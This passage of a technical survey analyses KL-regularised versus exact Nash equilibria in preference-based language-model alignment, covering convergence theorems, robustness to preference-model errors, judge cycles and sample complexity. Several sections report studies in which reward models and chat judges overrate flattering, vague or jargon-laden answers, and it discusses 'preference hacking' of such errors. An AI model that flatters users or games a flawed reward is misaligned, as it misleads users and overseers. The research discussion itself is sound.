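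The strength of the legitimacy argument depends on what the comparisons represent. Annotators are seldom a representative sample of the people a model affects, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that unrepresentative data could align models with the wrong values. When GPT-4 does the rating, as it did for UltraFeedback, the comparisons are not people's votes at all. The reference policy also contains some human judgement, since people often write or select the demonstrations. Some of its habits may be deliberate, such as refusing to help with a crime, and a developer may have good reason to keep them even if most annotators prefer otherwise. The argument is therefore strongest for incidental habits, such as stock phrases and a preference for the most common view on a disputed question, but a KL penalty does not distinguish these from deliberate ones.

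### Does training need the penalty to converge?

A researcher who prefers the exact equilibrium might still keep the penalty, thinking that training requires it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) challenge this reason in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, using an algorithm called optimistic multiplicative weights update.

The ordinary version, multiplicative weights, raises the logit of each response in proportion to its win rate against the current policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that mostly plays rock then shifts toward paper, later toward scissors and eventually back toward rock. The optimistic version takes each step twice:

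1. It makes a provisional update with the most recent win rates.
2. It computes the win rates against the provisional policy.
3. It goes back to the starting point and makes the actual update with the new win rates.

Looking ahead in this way dampens the cycling, so the final policy can converge without a penalty.

Chen and colleagues prove that after an initial "burn-in" period the policy approaches an exact equilibrium at a linear rate, so each tenfold reduction in the error takes about the same number of additional steps. Under the guarantee for Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, each tenfold reduction in the duality gap multiplies the total number of steps by about ten, and under the one for Wang and colleagues' method, by about a hundred. Chen and colleagues' theorem holds for any learning rate below 1, even when there are many exact equilibria.

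Of these equilibria, the algorithm reaches the one nearest to the starting policy in KL divergence. If training starts from μ, this is the same equilibrium that the regularized solutions approach as τ goes to zero. μ therefore still has some influence on the result even without the penalty.

The theorem's main assumption is that some exact equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This rules out a majority winner, because the only exact equilibrium would then give that winner every time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case in which the social choice argument for the exact equilibrium is simplest. The assumption also rules out any response outside the Smith set. It is unrealistic for a language model, which can produce gibberish, because every possible text would have to win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium. An earlier theorem by Chen-Yu Wei and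 colleagues, from 2020, covers a majority winner because it requires only that the equilibrium be unique, but its bounds on training time can grow exponentially where those of Chen and colleagues grow polynomially.

Even polynomial growth is a problem for text. The bound on the burn-in period grows with the square of the number of responses and the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. That probability is at most one divided by the number of responses, so the bound grows at least as fast as the eighth power of that number. Chen and colleagues say their analysis is not tight, and actual training may be much faster. They also cite Yang Cai and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that algorithms of this kind can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two actions.

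Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial games. With 10 responses and a separate parameter for each, it converged at a linear rate in every game, while methods with a fixed penalty stopped improving at an error that depended on the penalty's strength. With 100 responses and a neural network, it did better than the alternatives. Three of the competing methods, including Wang and colleagues', failed to converge. Chen and colleagues think this may be because they allowed only ten optimization steps for each inner problem. They lacked the resources to test the algorithm on a language model.

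These results weaken the argument from convergence but do not refute it. They show that a permanent penalty is not necessary in principle, and Wang and colleagues' method, which replaces the reference policy during training, supports this. Whether an unpenalized method works as reliably on a language model is a separate, practical question. A developer who can train without the penalty needs another reason to keep it in the target.

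### Do the guarantees survive learned preferences?

In practice, P̂ defines the game. The exact equilibrium of P̂ is a maximal lottery for the predicted votes, and it satisfies majority rule, clone consistency and the other properties with respect to those predictions. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the preference model as a distortion of P* and examines which distortions preserve these properties for the real votes.

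For the exact equilibrium to select a majority winner, the preference model only has to predict the correct side of every pairwise vote. If 60% of people prefer A to B and P̂ predicts 70%, the exact equilibrium still gives A every time. The regularized equilibrium is more sensitive to such errors. At τ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of A by 2.7 if P̂ correctly predicts 60%, but by 7.4 if P̂ predicts 70%. Those who favour the exact equilibrium can therefore claim that it is robust to a preference model that is overconfident but gets the majorities right.

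The exact equilibrium is less robust when a prediction falls on the wrong side of 50%. If P̂ wrongly predicts that a majority prefers some odd response to every alternative, the exact equilibrium of P̂ gives that response every time. Shi and colleagues' condition covers all possible pairs, including pairs that hardly resemble anything in the data, and no finite set of comparisons can verify it.

The predictions for the two orderings of a pair must also sum to one to keep the equilibrium inside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one in Munos and colleagues' paper, do not guarantee this. A developer can easily fix the problem by querying the preference model in both orders and averaging P̂(y ≻ y′) with 1 − P̂(y′ ≻ y).

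### Is a lottery what people want?

Some researchers would object to the exact equilibrium even if P̂ were perfect. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the exact equilibrium always gives the first. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, who consider it unwise to disregard such a large minority. Xiao and colleagues instead propose a *preference-matching* policy, which gives each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its Bradley–Terry score. In this example, the policy gives the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time.

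Shi and colleagues prove that in the game without a penalty, no payoff that is a smooth function of the win probability between two responses makes the preference-matching policy the unique equilibrium for all possible scores. A payoff that also depends on the total number of responses would work, but that number is unknown and enormous for a language model.

The theorem no longer applies once a penalty is added. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning, which under the Bradley–Terry model is the difference between the two scores, then with a uniform reference policy and τ = 1 the fixed point is exactly the preference-matching policy. So a regularized equilibrium can give minorities a proportional share when the exact equilibrium does not. But this requires a uniform reference, and a pretrained μ would shift the shares toward the answers it already makes more likely. A uniform reference also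 brings back the problem of duplicates, because an answer that can be worded in more ways receives a larger share.

When majority preferences form a cycle, so that no answer beats all the others, the exact equilibrium is a random mix of answers, and two people who ask the same question may get contradictory ones. This is harmless for a question about a favourite colour, and on a matter of opinion it may be fairer than always taking one side. But users asking about a medicine or a tenancy may reasonably want the same answer each time, even if a majority prefers some alternative.

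## What happens to each equilibrium when the preference model is wrong?

Suppose that P̂ is slightly wrong about many pairs of responses but never badly wrong about any. The exact equilibrium is then safe without a penalty. Let P̂ differ from P* by at most ε on every pair, and let π̂ be an exact equilibrium of P̂. For any response y,

P*(y ≻ π̂) ≤ P̂(y ≻ π̂) + ε ≤ 1/2 + ε.

The first inequality holds because P̂ is off by at most ε, and the second because no opponent beats π̂ more than half the time according to P̂. If P̂ is never off by more than five percentage points, no opponent truly beats π̂ more than 55% of the time. For the regularized equilibrium π, the same argument gives the bound 1/2 + ε + τ[log(1/μ(y)) − KL(π‖μ)]. The last term is never negative at the response least likely under μ, so with errors this small the penalty can only weaken the guarantee.

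The proof uses only pairs in which one response comes from π̂, and only errors that favour that response, so errors about two responses that π̂ never gives do not affect the bound. But when P̂ overrates a response, π̂ is more likely to include it, which makes that error more likely to be one that affects the bound.

### Why "every pair" is too much to ask

UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts with a few responses each, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens to a single prompt, so P̂ has to extrapolate for almost all of them. Testing P̂ on held-out comparisons doesn't help much, because this measures the average error on responses like those in the data, while the bound depends on the largest error on any pair.

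If P̂ overrates a single response C enough to make it a majority winner, the exact equilibrium always gives C, however narrow its predicted wins are and however badly it would do with real people. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) call this kind of exploitation "preference hacking" in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*.

Independent random errors would rarely produce such a response, because they would have to favor C against every strong competitor. A systematic error can produce one more easily. If P̂ overrates some trait, a response with a lot of that trait gains against all the others at once.

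### A game with one doubtful response

Take a prompt with two possible responses. Response A is common. Response C is rare, with μ(C) = 0.001, and P̂ predicts that C beats A 70% of the time. C's win rate exceeds A's by 0.2 against any policy, so by the fixed point the regularized equilibrium satisfies

π(C)/π(A) = (0.001/0.999) × exp(0.2/τ).

The table covers two cases. In the first, P̂ is badly wrong and C truly beats A only 10% of the time. In the second, P̂ is right. Each entry is a policy's true win rate against an opponent that always answers A.

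| Penalty strength | Probability of C | Win rate if P̂ is wrong | Win rate if P̂ is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.497 | 0.501 |
| τ = 0.05 | 5.2% | 0.479 | 0.510 |
| τ = 0.02 | 95.7% | 0.117 | 0.691 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The penalty at τ = 0.1 prevents almost all of the damage if P̂ is wrong, but also almost all of the improvement if P̂ is right. The policy is the same in both cases because its formula depends only on μ, τ and the prediction of 70%, not on how many comparisons that prediction is based on, which might be a thousand or none. Gupta and colleagues make this criticism of the KL penalty in general.

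Much of the dispute about the right target is over which of the last two columns is more typical: a rare response whose high predicted win rate is wrong, or a better answer that stays rare because an older model seldom gave it.

A developer who could assign a probability q to P̂ being right wouldn't need to mix A and C. Against an opponent that always answers A, always answering C wins 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) of the time on average, which exceeds one half when q is above 2/3. The average win rate is linear in the probability of answering C, so at least one of the two pure policies, always A or always C, is as good as any mixture.

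The mixture makes more sense for someone who has no such probability and wants to limit the larger of the two losses. Answering C one time in three does about 13 percentage points worse than the better pure policy in either case. A penalty of τ = 0.032 produces that mixture. But the probability of C rises from 5% to 96% as τ falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the right τ depends on μ(C) and the predicted margin, which differ from prompt to prompt. Gupta and colleagues also report that KL regularization needs careful tuning, because too little allows overoptimization and too much prevents learning.

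The protection also depends on how rare the overrated response is under μ. At τ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues chose, the exponential is about 72 billion. The regularized equilibrium then produces C more than half the time unless μ produces it less than about once in 72 billion responses. A particular long text is easily that rare, but a style of writing usually isn't. If C is a style that μ uses in one response out of ten, the regularized equilibrium uses it 45% of the time even at τ = 0.1, and if P̂ is wrong, the policy wins only 32% of the time against an opponent that avoids the style.

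### Which equilibrium is more stable?

Retraining a preference model on slightly different data changes its predictions a little. In the game above, suppose the predicted chance that C beats A rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. The probability of C in the unregularized equilibrium then jumps from 0 to 1. In the regularized equilibrium, the odds of C increase by a factor of exp(0.002/τ), which is 1.02 at τ = 0.1 and 1.28 at τ = 0.008.

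A general bound follows from the fixed point. Let P₁ and P₂ be two preference models that differ by at most ε on every pair, and let π₁ and π₂ be their regularized equilibria for the same μ and τ. Take logarithms of the two fixed-point equations, subtract one from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over all responses. This gives

τ [KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁)] = P₁(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P₂(π₁ ≻ π₂).

Let D be the total variation distance between the policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. The right side is at most 2εD, because both models predict exactly 1/2 when a policy plays itself, so only the difference between the policies contributes. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates the two measures of distance, the left side is at least 4τD². Therefore

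D ≤ ε/(2τ).

At τ = 0.1, a change of one percentage point in the predictions shifts at most 5% of the regularized equilibrium's probability. At τ = 0.008, the bound is 62.5%, which rules out little. The regularized equilibrium always changes smoothly with the predictions, but it can still change quickly under the weak penalties that people use in practice.

Stability also has limited value, because a tiny change in P̂ can flip the exact equilibrium between two responses only when P̂ rates them almost equally. The bound of 1/2 + ε holds before and after the flip. If the true preferences are also close to even, people would hardly mind which response they get. The flip still matters if the responses differ in qualities that the comparisons don't capture, or if a developer wants the next version of a model to behave like the last one.

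The exact equilibrium sometimes changes smoothly rather than jumping. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle over three responses. When the types are equally common, the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3. If the first type's share falls to 1/3 − δ and the other two types grow equally, the equilibrium probabilities shift smoothly to 1/3 + δ/2, 1/3 + δ/2 and 1/3 − δ. In the same example, the policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward does jump, from always giving one response to always giving another as δ changes sign.

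In that example every majority is about two to one. When majorities are narrow, a small change in the preferences can break a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 51%. The exact equilibrium is an even mixture of the three. If C's share against A drops to 49%, A beats both of the others and the equilibrium gives A every time.

### *RSPO*'s toy game

*RSPO* includes a small example in which a penalty helps because the developer has the wrong game. One player chooses a number y to maximize, and the other a number y′ to minimize,

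(α/2)y′² + (y′ − 1)(y − 1) − (α/2)y².

The true game has α = 2, but the players can only use a surrogate with α = 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the true equilibrium as y = −0.2, y′ = 0.6 and the surrogate's as y = 0, y′ = 1. In 20 steps of self-play from a reference point, a penalty for leaving that point kept the players from reaching the surrogate's equilibrium. When the penalty's strength was well chosen, they also approached the true equilibrium faster than they did without it.

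This example is not a preference game, because the players choose numbers instead of distributions over responses and the payoffs are not win rates. More importantly, it assumes that the reference point and the surrogate's equilibrium are both close to the true equilibrium and on opposite sides of it. A path from the first to the second then passes near the true equilibrium, and a penalty of the right strength stops the players there. If the reference were on the same side as the surrogate's equilibrium but farther out, the penalty would leave the players farther from the true equilibrium than they would be without it.

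*RSPO* defends the assumption by noting that a preference model's errors typically have no positive relation to the reference policy. The assumption itself is stronger, since it puts the reference and the surrogate's equilibrium on opposite sides of the truth, but a weaker one may be enough. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular. If the reference and the surrogate's equilibrium are equally far from the truth in perpendicular directions, their midpoint is about 30% closer to it than either. So the penalty can help even without the toy game's arrangement, if the errors are unrelated to the reference.

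The reference policy and the preference model may share biases. If both learned from raters who like long answers, both will probably favor length, and staying near the reference policy will then do little to correct the preference model's bias.

The paper also justifies the penalty on the grounds that PairRM, the preference model used in its experiments, has only 0.4 billion parameters and may be too small to represent people's preferences well. One would expect the penalty to be useful with such a small model.

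### Traits that preference models overrate

Controlled tests have found systematic errors of the kind that can dominate an exact equilibrium. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 queries to produce pairs that differed mainly in that trait. Three people judged each pair, and the study compared the majority's choice with the choices of four open reward models and three general-purpose chat models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

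Overall, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For the reward models, the figure was above 50% for vagueness and jargon. The chat models chose the more flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Since the pairs isolate suspected weaknesses, these numbers don't estimate the error rate on ordinary comparisons, and 100 pairs per trait is a small sample. But it is fairly clear that the errors tend to favor answers with more of these traits. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between having more of a trait and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Response C in the game above could be an answer with such a trait, which people mildly dislike and the model rewards.

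The bias seems to start from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind all four reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs that penalized the five traits, the average rate of conflict fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Optimizing a policy against the reward model can then amplify the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers.

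But not every preference for form is an error. List formatting produced the fewest conflicts for the reward models, about 15%, because people liked lists too. In the training sample, when only one answer had a list, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, attributes many effects of length and formatting to tendencies in human judgment rather than annotation mistakes. Such tendencies are part of P*, so a perfect preference model would reproduce them, and the exact equilibrium of P* could consist almost entirely of lists. A penalty would then restrain something that people actually chose, whether or not they would endorse the choice on reflection.

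Efforts to remove one bias can create another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared long and short answers to mathematics questions and found that an older reward model favoured verbosity, while some of the best current ones overcorrect and penalize it. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that a fix for length is likely to shift optimization toward flattery and expressed confidence. The KL penalty has a practical advantage here, since a developer can use it without knowing which trait P̂ misjudges or in which direction. But the penalty restrains a trait only if that trait is rare in μ's output, and long answers and lists are common in the output of most chat models. The case for the penalty also requires that errors grow with distance from a particular reference policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results don't show whether they do, because GPT-4o wrote all the responses in their test.

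Averaging several judges is a good way to reduce these errors only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three inexpensive chat models judged 2,351 pairs on which none of them declared a tie. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each pair had only one human vote, and a careless vote can make all three judges look wrong at once, so the paper does not treat the figure as evidence of a shared bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared eight current models as judges of advertising in chatbot answers. Five of them agreed more with one another than with the other three. On this narrow task, a majority vote of all eight was less accurate than one small judge trained on human preferences.

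### Cycles without a divided population

The case for a pairwise preference model relies partly on cycles that come from real disagreement among people. Models acting as judges also produce cycles, but most of these look like noise. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare three chat models' answers to the same instructions. It produced cycles on 4–8% of the instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21–23% regardless of how much the models differed in quality. If these cycles reflected real disagreement among people, a weaker judge should not have produced several times as many.

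Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, causes some of the cycles. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers in both orders and averaging the results reduced the cycles by 17–44% compared with using a random order. Some cycles remained even where the judge had made the same choice in both orders. Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge's reasoning when answers are of similar quality.

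In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all groups of three summaries formed a cycle. A judge that answered at random would produce 25%. For every judge, at least half of the documents had no cycles, but one judge reached 30.4% on a single document. Ranking methods that remove cycles did not consistently bring the results closer to human rankings, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are sparse noise. They found the cycles mainly where the summaries differed only subtly. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is, and on the same collection of summaries its estimates were lower for judges with more cycles.

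A training experiment also suggests this. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small judges on comparisons made by a larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, with and without the comparisons that conflicted with a consistent ranking. They measured the share of responses that belong to at least one cycle, which gives much higher numbers than counting cyclic groups of three. Removing the conflicting comparisons, about a fifth of the data, lowered this share from 64.3% to 50.5%, and agreement with human annotators rose slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. Removing a random fifth had little effect on the cycles. If the conflicting comparisons had recorded real human preferences, we would expect removing them to reduce agreement, but a gain of 0.6 points is too small to be conclusive.

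False cycles add responses to the exact equilibrium that it would otherwise exclude. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60%, B to C by 90% and A to C by 90%, so the exact equilibrium of P* is to always answer A. Suppose P̂ is right about the first two pairs but predicts that C beats A 70% of the time. The exact equilibrium of P̂ then gives A four times in seven, B twice and C once, and under P* an opponent who always answers A beats it 59% of the time. The damage is smaller than in the game with two responses, where the same mistaken prediction made C the only answer. Here B still beats C under P̂, which limits how often the equilibrium can give C.

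If μ produces A and B equally often and C once in a thousand responses, the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 produces C only 0.2% of the time and loses to A 53% of the time. The penalty helps here too, again because the overrated response happens to be rare. When the three answers in a false cycle are nearly equal in quality, as they seem to be in most of the cycles in these studies, neither equilibrium loses much.

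Filtering out cycles before training P̂ would avoid the problem. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes such a filter, on the assumption that cycles are mostly random error. The paper acknowledges that some cycles are real, for instance when one answer is more accurate and another more creative, and that the filter may then discard valid preferences. A mixed equilibrium is supposed to represent people better than any single answer in these cases. To distinguish real cycles from noise, a developer would need repeated human judgments on the same pairs, which most preference datasets don't contain.

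## Which equilibrium can be learned from limited data?

An equilibrium of P̂ is useful only if it is hard to beat under P*. Whether it is depends on which responses people compared and how often. Several theorems give the number of comparisons a method needs. Most measure success in the game with the KL penalty, so they don't directly show how well a method approximates the unregularized equilibrium.

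### What the data must cover

Reward maximization is the simpler case. Suppose that μ generated the responses that people compared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well such data cover a policy π by the coefficient

C(π) = the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses y drawn from π.

The coverage coefficient equals 1 for μ itself and 100 for a policy that always gives a response that μ gives 1% of the time. A method has a *single-policy* guarantee if it can do about as well as any given policy with a number of comparisons that depends on that policy's coefficient alone. Methods that use the fitted scores without adjustment lack this guarantee, because one overrated, poorly covered response can lead to a bad policy. Methods that lower the scores of poorly covered responses can have it.

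In a game, that kind of caution is not enough. Suppose the data show that people are evenly split between A and B, and a third response, C, is too rare to appear. These data fit two cases equally well. In the first, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B. In the second, B beats C 75% of the time and C always beats A. Always answering A is an exact equilibrium in the first case, always answering B is one in the second, and the data cover both answers well. But an even mixture of A and B loses to C 62.5% of the time in either case, and no policy can keep its best opponent's win rate below 58.3% in both. More comparisons of A with B would not help. The same data would be enough for reward maximization, since either answer does as well as any policy that the data cover.

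The missing comparisons are between the equilibrium and C. *Unilateral coverage* requires the data to be informative about every pair in which one response comes from the equilibrium and the other is any response. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) define it in *Beyond Pessimism* using an extrapolation factor. For a given pair of responses, the factor is the largest ratio, over any two candidate preference models, of their squared disagreement on that pair to their average squared disagreement on the data. The unilateral coefficient, C_uni, bounds the factor's average when one player uses the equilibrium and the other uses any policy. Zhang and colleagues credit Qiwen Cui and Simon Du with a 2022 proof that, in the worst case, no method can solve a two-player zero-sum game from a fixed dataset without this kind of coverage.

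The KL penalty provides some coverage by itself. As the fixed point showed, the regularized equilibrium changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). Some response must be no more likely under π than under μ, so for every response

π(y)/μ(y) ≤ e^(1/τ).

C(π) is an average of these ratios, so it has the same upper limit. The limit also applies to the best reply to any policy, so only opponents within it matter. Data from μ therefore cover everything relevant at τ = 1. At Munos and colleagues' τ of 0.008, the limit is too high to help in practice, and an exact equilibrium has no limit.

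### Learning from a fixed dataset

Ye and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind for the preference game with a KL penalty. Their method keeps every candidate preference model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one and chooses the policy with the highest penalized payoff in the worst case over these models and all opponents. If P* is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy falls short of the regularized equilibrium of P* by at most

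4 √(2 log(N/δ) C/n),

where N is the number of candidate models, n the number of comparisons and C a coefficient for unilateral coverage. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The penalty strength does not appear in the formula, but it affects C, because a weaker penalty generally moves the equilibrium farther from μ.

Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets satisfy the coverage condition. They cite measurements from RLHF training in which the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two chat models from the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. They infer that the coefficient "probably explodes" in practice. But probability ratios determine the coefficient only in the worst case, where the preference model can learn nothing about one text from comparisons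 of another. If the model treats two wordings of an answer alike, a comparison of one also covers the other.

Zhang and colleagues proved a faster rate with a simpler method. They fit P̂ by least squares and compute its regularized equilibrium, with no allowance for uncertainty. A result from the previous section helps explain why this works: the regularized equilibria of two preference models are close if the models nearly agree on how one equilibrium does against the other. Let π̂ be the regularized equilibrium of P̂ and π that of P*. Since both models predict exactly 1/2 when π plays itself, their disagreement about π̂ against π equals

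Σ (π̂(y) − π(y)) [P̂(y ≻ π) − P*(y ≻ π)].

Every term involves a response's win rate against π, so errors about all other pairs drop out. If e is the largest error in these win rates, the same steps as before bound the total variation distance between π̂ and π by e/(2τ). The earlier bound had the same form but needed P̂ to be accurate on every pair.

The penalized payoff is also flat around its maximum, so a policy that is slightly off loses an amount proportional to the square of its distance from the equilibrium. That distance is proportional to e, and e² shrinks like 1/n. Under unilateral coverage, the policy's shortfall in the penalized game is therefore at most of order

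(1/τ + 1/τ³) C_uni log(N/δ)/n.

Halving this bound takes only twice as many comparisons, but the bound grows rapidly as τ shrinks. In the proof, the mean squared error is multiplied by 2/τ + 10/τ³, which is about 10,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 20 million at τ = 0.008. If we ignore constants and logarithms and treat the two coverage coefficients as equal to C, the new bound is smaller than Ye and colleagues' only when n exceeds C/τ⁶. That threshold is a million times C at τ = 0.1 and nearly four trillion times C at τ = 0.008. The method may do much better than its bound, but the theorem does not show that it learns quickly under the weak penalties used in practice.

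Computing the equilibrium of P̂ exactly would take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse a self-play procedure that starts from μ. After T steps, the procedure adds an error of order 1/(τ√T). Every policy it produces stays within the range of probability ratios that the penalty permits at the equilibrium.

### Collecting comparisons during training

A developer who can collect new judgements during training doesn't have to rely on an old dataset to cover the equilibrium. In each round of Ye and colleagues' online method, one policy, the main agent, plays the regularized equilibrium of the current preference estimate P̂. A second policy, the "enhancer", produces responses whose comparison with the main agent's is most uncertain. People then judge pairs with one response from each policy.

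The number of rounds depends on the *eluder coefficient*, which limits how often a new comparison can be surprising given the earlier ones. If this coefficient is d, about 2d rounds are enough, and the total number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows as d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Again the formula contains no τ and requires no coverage at the start. In an approximate version with a 7-billion-parameter model, three rounds produced a policy that beat an offline one 78% of the time, according to the preference model that had supplied the labels. The online run also received more labels, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing which pairs to compare.

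Later papers state their results in terms of *regret*, the current policy's shortfall in the penalized game, summed over all rounds. If regret grows like √T over T rounds, the average shortfall falls like 1/√T. If it grows only like a power of log T, the average falls almost as fast as 1/T. In 2025, Wu and colleagues obtained the faster rate without a coverage assumption, but their bound includes a factor of e^(9/τ), which is about 10^39 at τ = 0.1.

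Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, replaced that factor with a coverage condition. They describe each response by d known features and assume that the log-odds of one response beating another are a bilinear function of the two sets of features, which still permits cycles. They also assume access to an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space, by at least an amount C_min. One player uses the equilibrium of the current estimate and the other samples from the exploration policy. Apart from constants, the regret is at most the smaller of

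d⁴ (log T)²/(τ C_min) and d² √T log T/√C_min.

The first bound grows only like 1/τ. The second does not involve τ and holds even without a penalty, so it also covers the exact equilibrium. The dependence on d is steep. Because C_min is at most 1/d, d⁴/C_min is at least 100,000 with ten features. For data with many features but simple structure, Lee and colleagues also give a method that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret depends on d only through C_min and logarithms, but it grows like √(T/τ) or, in a bound without τ, like T^(2/3).

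The proof uses only the strong convexity of the penalty, meaning that the penalty curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The fast rate therefore holds for other strongly convex penalties as well as KL.

Without deliberate exploration, learning can be extremely slow. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study INPO, a standard method that collects comparisons only between responses from its current policy. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO's policy stays far from the regularized equilibrium until it has drawn more than about δe^(1/(4τ))/4 samples. For δ = 0.1, this bound is about 900 billion samples at τ = 0.008, but less than one at τ = 0.1, where it rules out nothing. Learning can be this slow because the limit on π/μ allows a response to be so rare under μ that sampling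 practically never finds it, yet so good that the regularized equilibrium gives it often.

Ordinary training seems far from this worst case. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, INPO ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts with a τ of 0.0025. At that τ, the threshold would exceed 10^41 samples. Yet INPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a chat model as judge, rose from 34.8% to 53.7%. The method clearly found better responses, though even a large improvement doesn't show that the policy came near an equilibrium.

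Nan and colleagues offer two remedies:

- *ENPO* adds a policy that searches for opponents about which the data are least informative, and a term that keeps each update near the last policy. Its regret grows like √T, and the explicit dependence on τ is roughly 1/τ² instead of exponential. The theorem assumes a finite set of policies that contains the regularized equilibrium and nearly all the updates that the ideal algorithm would make.
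- *BENPO* assumes that P* belongs to a finite set of preference models and that the developer can solve the penalized game exactly for any of them. Its regret is at most of order d log(T)/τ, where d is again an eluder coefficient.

ENPO's rate is worse when measured in comparisons instead of rounds. Round t uses on the order of t³ comparisons, so T rounds use about T⁴. Halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds, and therefore about 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the number of comparisons.

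They also list Lee and colleagues' result among those that depend exponentially on 1/τ under a KL penalty, but the theorem as Lee and colleagues state it has no such factor. The penalty enters through its strong convexity, which for KL does not depend on τ or μ.

### The error that these rates leave out

All the fast rates measure the shortfall in the penalized game, so a method that finds the regularized equilibrium of P* has zero error, however far that equilibrium is from the exact one. This is the right measure for someone who wants the regularized equilibrium itself, as Ye and colleagues do, but someone who wants the exact equilibrium of P* has to add the shift between the two.

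Let g be the shortfall of a learned policy π̂, that is, how far the best opponent's penalized payoff exceeds 1/2. An opponent that always gives response y pays τ log(1/μ(y)) and collects τ KL(π̂‖μ). Its true win rate therefore satisfies

P*(y ≻ π̂) ≤ 1/2 + g + τ [log(1/μ(y)) − KL(π̂‖μ)].

The exploitability of π̂ under P* is at most the estimation error g plus a shift of at most τL, where L = log(1/μ(y)) and y is the response least likely under μ. More data reduces g but not the shift.

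Suppose that g is at most K/(τn), as in the bounds with a single factor of 1/τ, where K stands for everything else, such as coverage and the complexity of the preference model. The total K/(τn) + τL is smallest at

τ = √(K/(nL)),

where it equals 2√(KL/n). The table uses an illustrative K of 10 and an L of log 10, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, where μ gives the rarest response 10% of the time.

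| Comparisons | Bound at τ = 0.1 | Bound at τ = 0.01 | Best τ | Bound at best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | above 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.033 | 0.0066 | 0.030 |
| 10 million | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.00066 | 0.0030 |

A fixed τ stops helping once the shift dominates. With a hundred times as much data, the best τ is ten times smaller. Under Zhang and colleagues' bound, which has a factor of 1/τ³, the best τ falls only as n^(−1/4), so the same increase in data makes it about three times smaller.

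At the best τ the total error falls like 1/√n, so the fast rate is lost. Lee and colleagues' second bound falls at least as fast and needs no penalty. The calculation also doesn't prove that a positive τ is best, because it compares upper bounds. The previous section showed that if P̂ is accurate on every pair, the exact equilibrium of P̂ is safe and the penalty can only weaken the guarantee. The statistical case for the penalty applies when P̂ is accurate only on some pairs, such as those involving the regularized equilibrium.

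The calculation also treats K as fixed, although weakening the penalty moves the equilibrium toward responses with less data. If only the limit on π/μ ensures coverage, K can grow like e^(1/τ). Keeping e^(1/τ)/n below 1 then requires τ to be above 1/log n, which is 0.091 for 60,000 comparisons and 0.056 for 60 million, so the shift shrinks only like 1/log n.

### Would a chi-squared penalty do better?

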